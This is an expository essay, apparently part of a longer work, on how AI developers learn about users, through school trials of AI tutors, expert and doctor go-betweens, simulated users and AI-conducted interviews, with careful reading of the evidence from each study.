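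In a design workshop, teachers and pupils try out or sketch ideas before engineers build them. A teacher might point out that a 20-minute exercise won't fit into a lesson that loses ten minutes to handing out tablets. Workshops are good for finding such obstacles, but developers can't tell from people's preferences what will teach them best.

### Testing pupils a week later

Testing pupils later, without the tool, shows what they still know. Suppose a class with an AI tutor scores 70% at the end of a lesson and 50% a week later, while a class with textbooks scores 65% and then 55%. A developer who tested only at the end of the lesson would choose the tutor, although the textbook class remembered more.

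*Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Researchers randomly assigned the pupils to use practice software with or without AI help. A week later, the pupils took a test on material they had practised and material they hadn't. During practice, pupils with AI help worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered more accurately. Either version could therefore look better on a dashboard, depending on whether it showed accuracy or the number of questions attempted.

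*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) appears to summarise the same experiment. AI help improved accuracy on the next question, but its effect on the test a week later, though positive, was small and uncertain.

### How Google built LearnLM

Google used several of these methods to develop LearnLM, a version of its Gemini model trained for teaching. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024) gives the first full account. The team held workshops and interviews with learners and teachers, and ran sessions in which a hidden person played the AI tutor. It also worked with Arizona State University. The team developed seven benchmarks from principles of learning science. Some were automatic and others relied on human judges. Teachers and learners preferred the new tutor to a version of Gemini that had been instructed to teach but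 not trained for it, though their preference did not show that anyone learned more from the new tutor.

Within months, Google changed its approach. *LearnLM* (2024) explains that the team had found ideal tutoring too difficult to define across so many ages, subjects, cultures and products. Makers of educational products apparently most wanted a model that reliably followed their instructions, so the team trained LearnLM to do that. The main evaluation at this stage relied on experts, so Google still needed a trial with pupils.

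### Human tutors who edited LearnLM's messages

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in five British secondary schools in May and June 2025. The 165 pupils, aged 13 to 15, were in classes that already used Eedi, an online maths platform, for an hour a week. When pupils in one group got a question wrong, they saw a prewritten hint. Pupils in the other group entered a text chat instead, and Eedi chose at random whether a human tutor wrote every message or LearnLM drafted each one for a human tutor to approve, edit or replace.

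LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. Tutors sent 74.4% of them unchanged, and edited only one or two characters, usually an emoji, in another 2%. A later review found five factual errors and nothing harmful.

Developers can learn more about teaching from the other edits. Tutors made 44.3% of their edits to adjust the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience. One tutor described a typical reaction as "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing." Another 19.5% of edits changed the tone or added a personal touch, such as greeting a pupil the tutor had helped before. Nearly all the drafts that tutors changed would have passed a check for factual accuracy.

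The approval rate may still somewhat overstate the quality of LearnLM's messages. When tutors were asked to name LearnLM's most useful feature, 82.4% chose being able to help several pupils at once, and a tutor with several chats open may approve a message that is only acceptable.

| | Prewritten hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a human tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on second attempt at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
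| Correct on first question of the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Pupils did 5.5 percentage points better on the next topic after a chat with LearnLM than after one with a human tutor alone. The 95% interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, so the advantage is likely but not certain. The next topic could follow soon after the chat, so this was not a delayed test.

The result is weak evidence of how LearnLM would perform without supervision. If each chat contained eight drafts and tutors had a 25.6% chance of editing each one, only about 9% of chats would contain no edits. Some tutors also said they learned new ways of teaching from the drafts. If they used these in their own chats, the trial would have understated LearnLM's advantage.

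### Three larger trials reported in 2026

*Teaching with Gemini* covers a trial of Gemini's Guided Learning feature in Sierra Leone. Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, which offers hints and questions but withholds answers. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested a study assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o at the University of Maryland. The last row of the table gives effects in standard deviations.

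| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,763 pupils in 48 classes at 12 schools | Pupils behind in maths at 18 middle schools | 2,379 students of 30 instructors |
| Unit of randomisation | Classes | Year groups within schools | Instructors |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Comparison group | Ordinary maths lessons | Usual remedial lessons, often with other software | The same or similar courses without the tool |
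| Use | 69% of pupils reached the 12 hours requested | The median pupil wrote to the tutor on a third of practice days | About 15% of students ever used it |
| Effect | +0.26 on a maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year on a maths test | −0.37 in final grades within the same course; −0.29 across all courses |

These numbers don't rank the three tools, because the lessons, the tests and the comparison groups were all different.

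### Sierra Leone: good chats and uneven gains

Teachers in Sierra Leone planned each lesson, wrote the opening prompts and led a class discussion after pupils had worked with Gemini in pairs. The comparison classes had neither Gemini nor lessons built around it, so the trial measured the combined effect of Gemini and the lessons. An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, set the maths tests and scored them without knowing which group each pupil was in. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be very small or very large.

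The chats went well, judging by the logs. According to another Google model's classification of the messages, 97.4% were on topic, and pupils were mostly trying to build their skills or understanding instead of asking for answers.

Gains in test scores were much less even. Pupils who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while those who started one below gained about 0.06. The estimated effect was +0.35 in Grade 8 but −0.08 in Grade 7. Only 16 classes were in Grade 7, so chance may explain part of that difference. Because pupils shared devices, the researchers couldn't link chats to individual scores and so couldn't check whether weaker pupils had used Gemini differently.

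Teachers suggested some reasons in focus groups after the trial. Eleven mentioned pupils' difficulties with reading and writing, and three said Gemini's replies were too long. Gemini also gave different examples on different tablets, which made it hard to teach the whole class together. Pupils were used to a teacher saying "Correct" and asking the class to clap, so one teacher had to explain that "Exactly!" was praise, though someone reading only the log would think the reply had encouraged them.

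The reading test didn't confirm the teachers' main explanation, because pupils with lower reading scores gained about as much as the others. Many teachers had paired stronger pupils with weaker ones, so good readers may have helped poor ones. There may also have been too few good readers for the test to show a difference.

The focus groups also revealed a problem with the trial. Monitors had recorded only two cases of a comparison pupil sitting in on a Gemini lesson. But teachers said they had consulted colleagues in the other group about how to teach each topic, and one had organised extra classes for comparison pupils. This probably reduced the measured effect.

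### Tennessee: a tutor that pupils seldom asked

In Tennessee, the year groups chosen for the program used Khan Academy and Khanmigo in remedial maths sessions that pupils already attended. Pupils averaged about 30 minutes of practice a week. In the second year, when the researchers could match messages to exercises, 96% of pupils tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. A mathematical question or a step of reasoning appeared in 14.5% of messages. Most of the others were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

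Khan Academy could have found all this in its own logs, but not what pupils would have learned without the program. From the logs alone, it could also have overestimated how much the tutor helped. Pupils who chatted more had slightly higher test scores, but this link disappeared once Oreopoulos and Low accounted for how many skills pupils had mastered during practice.

The randomised comparison showed a modest gain of about 0.007 standard deviations per hour of practice. Earlier research on Khan Academy without AI had found about 0.005 on average and 0.009 in classes that used their practice time most efficiently. The practice exercises could therefore account for the whole gain. The trial can't rule out some benefit from Khanmigo, because no group used Khan Academy without it.

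Khan Academy uses pupils' scores on the maths test to choose their exercises, so the test was not completely separate from the product. Oreopoulos and Low plan to add results from the state's annual test, which has no such link.

### Maryland: a large loss with few users

The University of Maryland developed its own study assistant. According to Barshay, the provost asked Liu to test it before the university offered it to all 40,000 students. Liu and colleagues found that grades were lower in courses with the assistant. Recorded participation, which includes quizzes, discussions and submitted assignments, fell by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

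In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) doubts that access to the assistant lowered grades by an average of 0.37 standard deviations, because only about 15% of students with access ever used it. If the other 85% were unaffected, users' grades would have to fall by an average of about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student to the bottom 1% of the class.

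Access could also have affected students who never used the assistant, for example if their instructors set fewer online activities or graded differently. Chance could explain the result too, since a few strict graders among 30 instructors can make a large difference. The trial is better evidence that access led to little use than that AI tutoring lowers grades. By default the assistant answered directly, and only two instructors ended the semester with it in tutor mode, which guides students towards an answer.

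*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, a gain of 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Instructors designed the AI tools, and students usually took supervised exams on paper. The researchers also compared each class with its own past results, which helps account for strict graders. The better result suggests that instructors' involvement may matter, although the trials differed in other ways too.

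### What developers say they changed

Chalkbeat reports that Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, called its AI tutor, Khanmigo, a "non-event" for most students. Oreopoulos and Low cite Khan Academy's explanation that students had not been seeking out the tutor's help, and that many struggled to put their questions into words. Developers can detect the first problem by counting messages, but to understand the second they need to look more closely at what students are trying to do.

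In January 2026, Khan Academy began opening Khanmigo automatically shortly after an exercise page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. A broader redesign, which activates the tutor throughout practice, reached schools after the trial's lessons ended, so the trial did not test whether the redesign works better.

Khan is more selective in his blog post *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, where he "anchor[s] on" a gain of 0.14 standard deviations. The paper includes that figure, but as an estimate for pupils who took part throughout the second year. The average effect for everyone assigned to the program was about half as large, and neither number measures the effect of the AI tutor alone.

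Google's accounts of the Sierra Leone trial differ in a similar way. *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* promotes the trial as evidence of AI's "positive profound effect" on learning. *Teaching with Gemini* is more candid, reporting that stronger pupils gained most, the opposite of what Google wants, and saying that the intervention was not a technological fix. The team now suspects that motivation, reading and digital skills hold weaker pupils back, and plans to link particular tutoring moves to pupils' results in future trials. The findings have so far changed Google's research plans, but the report names no resulting change to Gemini.

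### Consent, teachers' time and replaced models

Linking chats to results would help developers, but it would also create a record of each child's mistakes. In Sierra Leone, the researchers obtained consent from parents and teachers and agreement from pupils, and removed personal details from the chats before analysing them. They restricted Gemini to pupils aged 13 or older and excluded classes with many younger children if the school had nowhere else to put those children. The trial therefore provides little evidence about younger children.

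Schools that take part in studies may also be unusual. The British classes already used Eedi every week. In Tennessee, the researchers excluded one school because staff had moved pupils between year groups against the random assignment, and another because it lacked the staff to run its remedial program. The exclusions were sensible, but a company selling to schools will meet the same problems.

Teachers bear much of the burden of a trial. Those in Sierra Leone spent five to six hours in training and then had to prepare each Gemini lesson. One described pupils calling for help from all sides, and another said the sessions disrupted the planned curriculum. Developers could pay schools for teachers' time, though payment might make teachers less willing to criticise the product.

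Pupils may also work harder because a tool is new. Teachers in Sierra Leone saw children rushing to class, and eight weeks may be too short for that excitement to fade. In Tennessee, pupils who first got the program in the second year gained 0.22 standard deviations that year, compared with 0.09 for those who had also used it in the first year. The difference would fit a novelty effect, but the groups were small, and pupils who improved enough could leave the remedial sessions.

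Developers have often replaced a model by the time its trial results are published. Gemini 3.0 Pro replaced 2.5 Pro during the last three weeks of the Sierra Leone trial, and Google published the results six months after the trial ended. The British trial used a version of LearnLM based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and its report already recommended Gemini 2.5 Pro instead. A newer model might write shorter replies or judge a pupil's patience better, but pupils would still have to ask it for help.

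Researchers can shorten the delay by adding new models to a trial that is already running. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigns students from all subjects to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and adds new AI tutors as they become available. It measures learning gains on the GRE, an American exam for entry to postgraduate courses. However, adding tutors leaves fewer students for each one. If 1,200 students are divided among 12 AI tutors instead of four, each tutor gets 100 instead of 300, and the margin of error for each is about 1.7 times as wide.

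## Experts, go-betweens and simulated users as substitutes for direct contact

A trial with pupils takes months, so a developer who needs an answer this week will usually ask a teacher what pupils find hard. The teacher is a go-between, a person or system that reports on the domain to developers. Other go-betweens include clinician advisers, user researchers, data annotators, and language models that either play a patient or interview real patients and summarise what they say.

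A human go-between, such as a doctor, often does well on the three tests of independence, because the AI system had no influence on what the doctor saw in 20 years of practice. But the doctor chooses what to remember and how to describe it, and can be confidently wrong.

### What neurologists thought migraine patients wanted to know

In the early 1990s, a team at the University of Pittsburgh built a computer system to explain migraine to patients (Buchanan, Moore and colleagues, 1995, *An intelligent interactive system for delivering individualized information to patients*). Patients answered questions about their headaches, and after the doctor's diagnosis the system produced a personal information sheet with phrases they could click on to learn more. The team assumed that patients knew little about migraine and wanted textbook facts about the body and the drugs, and neurologists told them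 that both assumptions were right.

The team, which included the anthropologist Diana Forsythe, then spent 70 hours watching neurology appointments and interviewed 12 people with migraine outside the clinic. Patients knew a great deal from experience. They most urgently wanted to know whether they had a brain tumour or a stroke. Questions about how their drug worked came near the bottom of the list. Many feared that migraine could kill them but tended not to tell the doctor.

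Neurologists had little chance to hear this. Buchanan and colleagues cite earlier research on 21 medical conversations in which patients asked only 9% of the 771 questions, or about three per conversation. Ferguson writes in *Necessary Reading* that the doctors also knew people don't die of migraine, so they considered the question trivial and somehow discouraged it.

More experience would not have corrected the mistake. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients fear dying but only a tenth of them say so, while 20 worry about side effects and all of them say so. After 5,000 patients, a doctor has heard 200 mention dying and 1,000 mention side effects. The doctor will be very sure that side effects are the more common worry, even though twice as many patients fear dying.

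The fieldwork led the team to include reassurance about tumours and strokes in every patient's sheet and to offer menus of questions that patients had raised. When 16 people with headaches tried the system, 12 said they had learned something they would not have asked their doctor. The team collected these opinions with an interviewer sitting beside the patients, and did not measure whether anyone's health improved.

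Forsythe later wrote a more critical account of the project, which Ferguson quotes and summarises. According to this account, the team included two doctors but no nurses, although nurses spent more time with patients and had more experience of teaching them. Four other team members had migraine and had told Forsythe privately about their pain and fear, but in meetings they let the doctors, neither of whom had migraine, speak for patients. The interviews had also suggested domestic violence as a possible cause of women's migraines, but the team left it out.

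Developers of newer products can make a similar mistake. *Mobile App-Based Interactive Care Plan for Migraine* reports a survey in which 31 of 51 patients found an app's lessons useful, but only about half found that the lessons matched their personal needs. The lessons suited people with a new diagnosis, whereas most of the app's users had already seen a neurologist for frequent migraine.

### What gets lost on the way

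A doctor sees patients during appointments but doesn't see the bus journey home, the argument about sick leave or the tablets left in a drawer. Patients who gave up on treatment may never come back to explain why. A doctor can also report a patient's symptoms accurately without knowing which one the patient most wants relieved.

A user researcher might spend an hour with each of 20 customers and then write one page for the engineers. Suppose a customer stops using a banking app because her son can read her balance in the notifications on her phone. If the page lists this as "privacy concerns", an engineer may add another password, which would make the app more annoying and leave the balance in the notifications.

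A teaching adviser has known fractions for so long that they may struggle to remember which step was confusing. Pupils also tell adults that they understand when they don't. As a result, the adviser may recommend a clearer explanation of a step that pupils already find easy.

Losses build up when information passes through several people. If three go-betweens in a chain each pass on 70% of the important information they receive, the developer gets roughly 34% of it.

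### Users arrive late, and usually through someone else

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how people in companies try to make AI fair, safe and understandable. Before 2022, practitioners said they should involve users, but researchers found little evidence that they did. Since 2023, more companies have asked users to test products and look for failures that staff would miss.

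Most of this involvement is still indirect and late. User researchers and customer-support staff pass on what users think, typically after the team has settled the product's main features. By then a user can report a bad answer but has little chance of persuading anyone that the product solves the wrong problem. Developers also can't safely guess what users want. One survey in the review found that the American public cared more than practitioners did about transparency, accountability and privacy.

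Some obstacles are practical. Managers hesitate to show unfinished features to outsiders, and restrictions on collecting demographic data make it hard to recruit people from a particular group. Experts are expensive and busy, and practitioners in two of the studies said that attempts to have experts evaluate a model had failed because of small budgets and conflicting schedules.

Annotators read the raw cases one by one and could notice when the instructions force them to give a misleading label. But many work for outside vendors under tight deadlines, with few ways to raise a problem, so Deng and colleagues conclude that their insights rarely reach developers. Generative AI can put more distance between developers and users, because the company that trains a model may have no access to its users' data, which belongs to the company that built the app.

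The review relies heavily on practitioners' own accounts of their work. Researchers interviewed practitioners in 106 of the studies but observed them at work, a method called contextual inquiry, in only three. If practitioners exaggerate how often they talk to users, they have less contact with users than the review suggests. Most of the studies also deal with older kinds of machine learning, so companies that build chatbots may behave differently.

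### Twelve weeks with a team that ran short of experts

Szymanski spent 12 weeks in summer 2025 inside a team of three developers at a private American university, observing their work for *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026). The developers were building InstructAI, a chatbot to advise university instructors on teaching.

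The developers wanted recordings of consultants at the university's teaching centre, who gave instructors such advice every day. They dropped the idea because recording required extra consent and could have made instructors less willing to talk. They then staged some consultations, but could recruit only four people to play the client, and the transcripts needed a lot of editing.

Next they built a simulated instructor, a chatbot that asked for teaching advice, and paid 18 experts by the hour to answer it. This produced more than 130 written conversations, about seven per expert. The conversations contained real expert advice, but they could not show what instructors actually ask, because a model had chosen the questions.

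Another model rated the simulated instructor good to excellent, based partly on the range of concerns it raised. An expert who used it found that the problems kept repeating, could manage only two or three conversations at a time, and looked for unusual ones to stay interested. The grading model may have rated each conversation separately, so it would not have detected the repetition. If experts skip common problems because they are dull, developers also get less advice on them.

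The 130 conversations were too few for training, so the team generated 1,000 synthetic ones in the same style and, for lack of time, used them without checking them. The larger dataset may have made the chatbot's style more consistent, but it could not add knowledge the experts had not written down.

The developers tried to turn expert judgement into written criteria that a model could use to grade the chatbot. They held three 90-minute workshops with two experts in each. Some experts lost track of whether they were judging the chatbot or the criteria, and they could not reword a criterion and immediately see how the scores changed. Experts then tried rating whole conversations, but this was so tedious that the developers took over. The developers adjusted the grading model's instructions until its rankings came closer to people's, though its scores could still shift when someone added to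 the prompt.

By the end, models had simulated the instructor, generated the extra training data and done much of the grading. Students, who should benefit from better teaching, took no part in the work that Szymanski and colleagues describe. Most of these decisions were reasonable responses to obstacles, and privacy was a good reason not to record instructors. The study covered one small academic team and ended before the chatbot was in use, so nobody knows how much the shortcuts harmed it.

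A company might get less from its experts than the university did. The consultants took part because they trusted their colleagues, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial project. Even on the university's project, one was uneasy about giving "tips and tricks" to a system that might take over the job.

### Whose expertise developers trust

Developers can also waste expertise they already have. *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development* (Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan, 2022) draws on 68 interviews with developers of AI for places with few resources. The developers treated experts such as farmers and radiologists as data collectors and gave them repetitive, standardised tasks. When the data was poor, the developers blamed the experts for being lazy, corrupt or disobedient, and tried to discipline them.

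If a health worker leaves the blood-pressure box empty because the clinic's cuff is broken, a developer who asks why will learn that the model can't rely on blood pressure in that clinic. If the developer instead assumes laziness and sends a reminder, the worker may invent a number.

*AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* (Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader version of this problem in American social work, home care and school teaching. Most workers in these fields are women, and others often underestimate their skill. An AI failure loop begins when developers or managers misunderstand the work and expect too much of AI. They leave workers out of the design and judge the tool by an unsuitable measure. Workers often can't refuse to use the tool, and they get blamed when it disappoints. Their expertise then looks even less valuable, so developers have less reason to consult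 them next time.

In home care, designers tend to favour the needs of higher-status health professionals over those of the aides who visit patients. In schools, teachers often have no say in which software they use, so its makers have less reason to learn how teachers work. The migraine team's decision to include doctors but not nurses fits the same pattern. Kawakami and colleagues developed the idea from existing research and their own fieldwork in these occupations. They make a good case that such loops happen but can't show how common they are.

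### Simulated patients, pupils and customers

A simulated user is a model that a developer has instructed to behave like a patient, pupil or customer. It is cheap to run and can hold thousands of conversations overnight. This makes it a good way to test whether a tutor ever gives away the answer, or how a health chatbot responds to someone in danger, without putting a real person at risk. Recent comparisons suggest that simulated users are much less reliable for answering questions about people than for testing a system in these ways.

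Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford compared real and simulated patients in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to get help. Language models that received the whole scenario named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used their normal sources of information. When a model played the patient, the figure was 60.7%.

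A developer who tested only with simulated patients would therefore have expected almost twice the real success rate. Real people often left out details that the chatbot needed, or did not pick the right suggestion from its reply. The participants were also acting out illnesses they did not have, and the chatbots were 2024 models. Newer chatbots may ask better questions, but a developer would still need to test them with real people to find out whether those people give more useful answers.

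Another problem with simulated pupils is that the model already knows the maths. It may pretend to be confused and then understand everything after one hint, which makes the tutor look excellent. In early 2026, Alexander Scarlatos and colleagues compared simulated pupils with real maths-tutoring conversations. Models that were only told to act like pupils did poorly. Models trained on real pupils' messages did much better but were still limited, and developers need real pupils to get those messages.

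Preethi Seshadri and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria try a shopping-service agent that developers usually test with simulated customers. The agent's success rate changed by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers overstated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. The simulations represented speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least accurately, so a company that relied on them would know least about customers its agent may already serve badly.

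Adding personal detail to simulated users helps, but less than one might hope. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues at Columbia University built "digital twins" of Americans from their answers to hundreds of questions, and in 2025 compared the twins with the same people in 19 new studies. The twins' answers were 75% accurate, and so were those of simulated people built from basic demographics alone. The correlation between the twins' answers and those of the real people was about 0.2, so the twins' answers accounted for roughly 4% of the variation between people.

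A simulation can easily have high accuracy and low correlation. If 90 of 100 customers like a product, a simulation that always answers positively is 90% accurate, but it can't identify any of the 10 who dislike the product or explain why they do.

### Interviews that AI conducts or summarises

When AI conducts an interview, a real person still answers the questions. In December 2025 Anthropic introduced Anthropic Interviewer, which uses its model Claude to interview people by text chat. Researchers set the goals and reviewed the questions, and Claude interviewed 1,250 professionals about their use of AI, for 10 to 15 minutes each. The interviews totalled about 260 hours, compared with 12.5 hours for the migraine team. Researchers analysed the transcripts with help from a model that looked for common themes.

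In the interviews, participants described working together with AI more than handing tasks over to it, by 65% to 35%. Anthropic's usage data had shown an almost even split of 47% to 49%. Both figures could be right for what they measure, because the two groups of people were different and users may rework an answer after they leave the chat, which the logs would not record.

The three tests separate these methods fairly clearly:

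| Evidence | Selection | Content | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor speaks for patients | Patients who came, as the doctor remembers them | Real experience, at second hand | The doctor's description |
| A model plays a patient | The developer's choice of characters | The model's text | A full log of the model's text |
| AI interviews a patient | People willing to talk to AI | Real answers to the model's questions | A transcript, or a model's summary |

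A developer could use another company's model to play the patient, so that its own system had no influence on the conversation. This would still not be independent contact, because no patient would take part and the conversation would provide no new evidence about patients.

When an AI conducts the interviews, choosing whom to interview needs the most care. Anthropic recruited 1,250 professionals through online work platforms, whose members are presumably comfortable with computers. It later invited Claude's users, and about 81,000 took part, but a sample of users, however large, can't show why other people avoid Claude.

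AI interviewers can be good at getting people to talk. In a 2025 experiment, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to a human interviewer or an AI voice. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both groups. Applicants interviewed by the AI got 12% more job offers, and 17% more of them were still in the job after a month. But job applicants want to talk, so the result may not hold for patients. A patient with an embarrassing fear might tell an AI more than they would tell a doctor, or might end the interview.

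Summaries are riskier than transcripts. If three of 1,000 patients hint that they are afraid of someone at home, a model that reduces the interviews to ten themes may well leave out those hints. As with patients' written comments, a person still needs to read some of the transcripts.

### Why developers still need go-betweens

Go-betweens have seen far more cases than any developer could. If a complication affects one patient in 500, a doctor who has treated 5,000 people has probably seen about ten cases, while a developer who interviews 12 patients has a 2.4% chance of meeting someone who has had it. Patients are also unlikely to know that two medicines are dangerous together, or that a comforting treatment doesn't work.

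Go-betweens can also protect people. The teaching consultants knew that instructors sometimes came to them with problems that could damage a career, and a social worker may know that a family should not have to tell its story to another stranger. In such cases, a careful second-hand account is better than an intrusive interview.

Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, studied eight AI projects in seven countries, including a text-message service for about 350,000 women in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria. Local experts explained users' needs to the engineers, organised the launch and watched how the tools worked in practice. The researchers conclude that people mattered more than technical expertise in making the systems safe and effective. But they interviewed ten developers, seven experts and no users,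 so this favourable account of go-betweens comes largely from the experts themselves and the developers they advised. Two of the researchers had also helped to build some of the tools.

A developer can use a few interviews to test whether a go-between, such as a doctor, knows what matters to patients. Before anyone talks to patients, the doctor writes down what they will say matters most. Someone from outside the clinic then interviews 12 of them. If 40% of patients have a certain fear and are willing to mention it, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one of the 12 will. If patients mention a fear that isn't on the doctor's list, the developer should ask patients about their fears and keep asking the doctor about rare complications.

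## How direct contact changes what developers believe

Interviews with 12 patients can show a developer that a doctor's list of patients' fears is incomplete. Contact can change developers' beliefs in other ways too, and four effects are worth separating:

- Correcting a fact: developers replace a wrong belief about something they already knew mattered, such as how long patients wait.
- Changing the problem: they decide that the system should do something different.
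- Revealing something unrecorded: they learn of an event or habit that their data leave out.
- Changing confidence: they become more or less sure of a belief, even if the belief stays the same.

One visit can have several of these effects. Confidence needs the most care because it can rise without the developer learning anything.

### Train patrols, sepsis and plant breeding

In *AI for Social Impact*, Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020) describe how direct contact corrected a mistaken assumption in their program for scheduling police patrols to catch fare evaders on Los Angeles trains. The program relied on officers being able to follow a fixed schedule, but late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting them, much as dim rooms and slow internet connections had disrupted Google's plans in Thai eye clinics.

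The researchers rebuilt the program as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model that bases each step on the current situation, so an officer who missed a train could still get useful instructions. In a 21-day test in 2013, the new patrols caught significantly more fare evaders than the usual ones. The test did not include the original schedules, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from correcting the mistake.

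Contact with clinicians changed how developers at Duke University's hospital understood the problem of sepsis. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) is their own account of Sepsis Watch, a tool that estimates emergency patients' risk of the condition. Front-line doctors proposed the project in 2016 to improve both detection and treatment. Clinicians told the team that most treatment failures came from poor follow-up, not missed cases, and one doctor urged it to "think beyond detection".

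Federal rules required hospitals to report whether they had completed a sepsis treatment protocol, which involved dozens of steps within six hours of detection. The team therefore designed most of the software's functions to monitor patients and track their treatment. A more accurate warning would have done little for a patient if staff had already noticed the sepsis but not fully treated it.

The team then used hospital records to help decide where to start. More than 40% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, and sepsis developed about two hours after admission on average, so the team ran its pilot there. The claim about follow-up had less visible support. The project's clinical lead had reviewed sepsis cases for years, but Sendak and colleagues report what clinicians felt and give no count of each kind of failure.

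Contact at Duke also revealed an unrecorded step in nurses' work. The design called for a nurse to watch the risk scores on an iPad and telephone the emergency doctor about each high-risk patient. An anthropologist with separate funding carried out 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation, and found that nurses had begun to read a patient's full chart before calling so that they could answer the doctor's questions. The designers had not planned this step, which took place outside the app.

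Another hospital that bought the software and told nurses to call as soon as a score turned red would be using a different system from the one Duke piloted. The difference could matter because only 20% of the patients the model marked as high risk had sepsis or went on to develop it. Sendak and colleagues think clinicians may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot and adjusted later.

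Karacic, Sergeeva and colleagues (2025), in *‘Drop your ML tools’*, followed machine-learning developers at a global plant-breeding company for 25 months. When the developers immersed themselves in the tools and objects that breeding experts used every day, they became less confident in assumptions they had taken for granted. This was useful because it led them to re-examine those assumptions, and they then changed how they built models and how they judged whether a model was good.

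### Developers who wanted experts "out the loop"

*When the Machine Meets the Expert* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021) reports a two-year study of developers building a system to help a large international organisation hire staff. At first, the developers wanted to get domain experts "out the loop". They hoped an algorithm would find the truth about candidates in the data, free of human opinion.

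The developers ended up combining machine learning with hiring experts' knowledge, after repeatedly leaving that knowledge out and bringing it back in. Van den Broek and colleagues attribute this to mutual learning, in which working closely with the technology made both developers and experts think about how they reached their conclusions.

An earlier paper, *Hiring Algorithms* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2019), appears to describe the same project and helps explain why neither group could manage alone. The company received more than 10,000 applications a year for 100 trainee jobs. In a pilot, more than 350 candidates and 40 top-performing employees played computer games that measured their mental and social skills, and answered questions on video. The algorithm then scored each new candidate by similarity to the top performers.

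The experts learned from the pilot that assessors had tended to choose extraverted candidates, even though the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. The company's recruiters took this as evidence of bias and repeated the finding to managers at selection events.

The algorithm also depended on human opinion, because the company had identified its top performers by their appraisal scores. With only 40 people in the sample, the margin of error on an average personality score is about 0.3 standard deviations, so chance could explain a modest difference. The pilot also provided no data on how rejected candidates would have performed, which is the selective labels problem again.

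People still disagreed after the system went live in 2018. Recruiters did not trust its scores for the video answers and assessed the videos themselves. They also departed from the fixed cut-off for rejecting candidates, and managers overruled some of the algorithm's assessments. The AI team blamed users for applying the system incorrectly. An observational study like this can explain how people changed their minds, but it can't show whether the combined system chose better employees than the old process.

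Sepsis Watch and the hiring system both date from before chatbots became common. Developers can now start with a general model that already contains a lot of textbook knowledge, so they may see less need to consult experts. But the university team that built a teaching chatbot in 2025 still needed experts, and Karacic and colleagues found a process much like the one in the hiring study.

Experts can work at a company without changing what anyone there believes. *Who and What Drives Algorithm Development*, a study of an AI start-up, quotes its chief executive as saying "we hire radiologists to annotate and we build". A colleague doubted that the company would know what to do with radiologists full time.

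Fitting AI tools to experts' existing work also has a drawback. After an attempt to use AI to identify cucumber traits went wrong, researchers at VU Amsterdam advised developers to support experts' everyday work instead of building ambitious tools. This advice is sensible when the work is sound, but a hiring tool that fitted the assessors' habits might have preserved their preference for extraverts.

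### Do teams with more contact build better products?

The best-known evidence comes from ordinary software. *Customer-Developer Links in Software Development* (Keil and Carmel, 1995) lists 15 ways for customers and developers to exchange information, including interviews, telephone support lines and trade shows. In 1994, Keil and Carmel visited 17 companies and asked a manager at each to describe one relatively successful and one relatively unsuccessful project.

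In 11 of the 14 complete pairs, the more successful project had used more links. The successful projects averaged 5.4 links and the others 3.2. If links had nothing to do with success, a result at least this lopsided would occur only about 3% of the time, so chance is not the main concern.

Direct links seemed especially important. Ten of the 14 less successful projects had one direct link or none and relied mostly on go-betweens or stand-ins for customers. *Lessons Learned to Improve the UX Practices in Agile Projects* (2022) describes how developers could misunderstand basic ideas about the users' work when the customer who spoke for those users would never use the product.

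Keil and Carmel suggest at least four links per project and expect little extra benefit after six or seven. These thresholds are only rough guides, since they come from averages in a small sample. Counting links also gives a trade show the same weight as a month of observation, and Keil and Carmel acknowledge that how developers use a link may matter more than how many they have.

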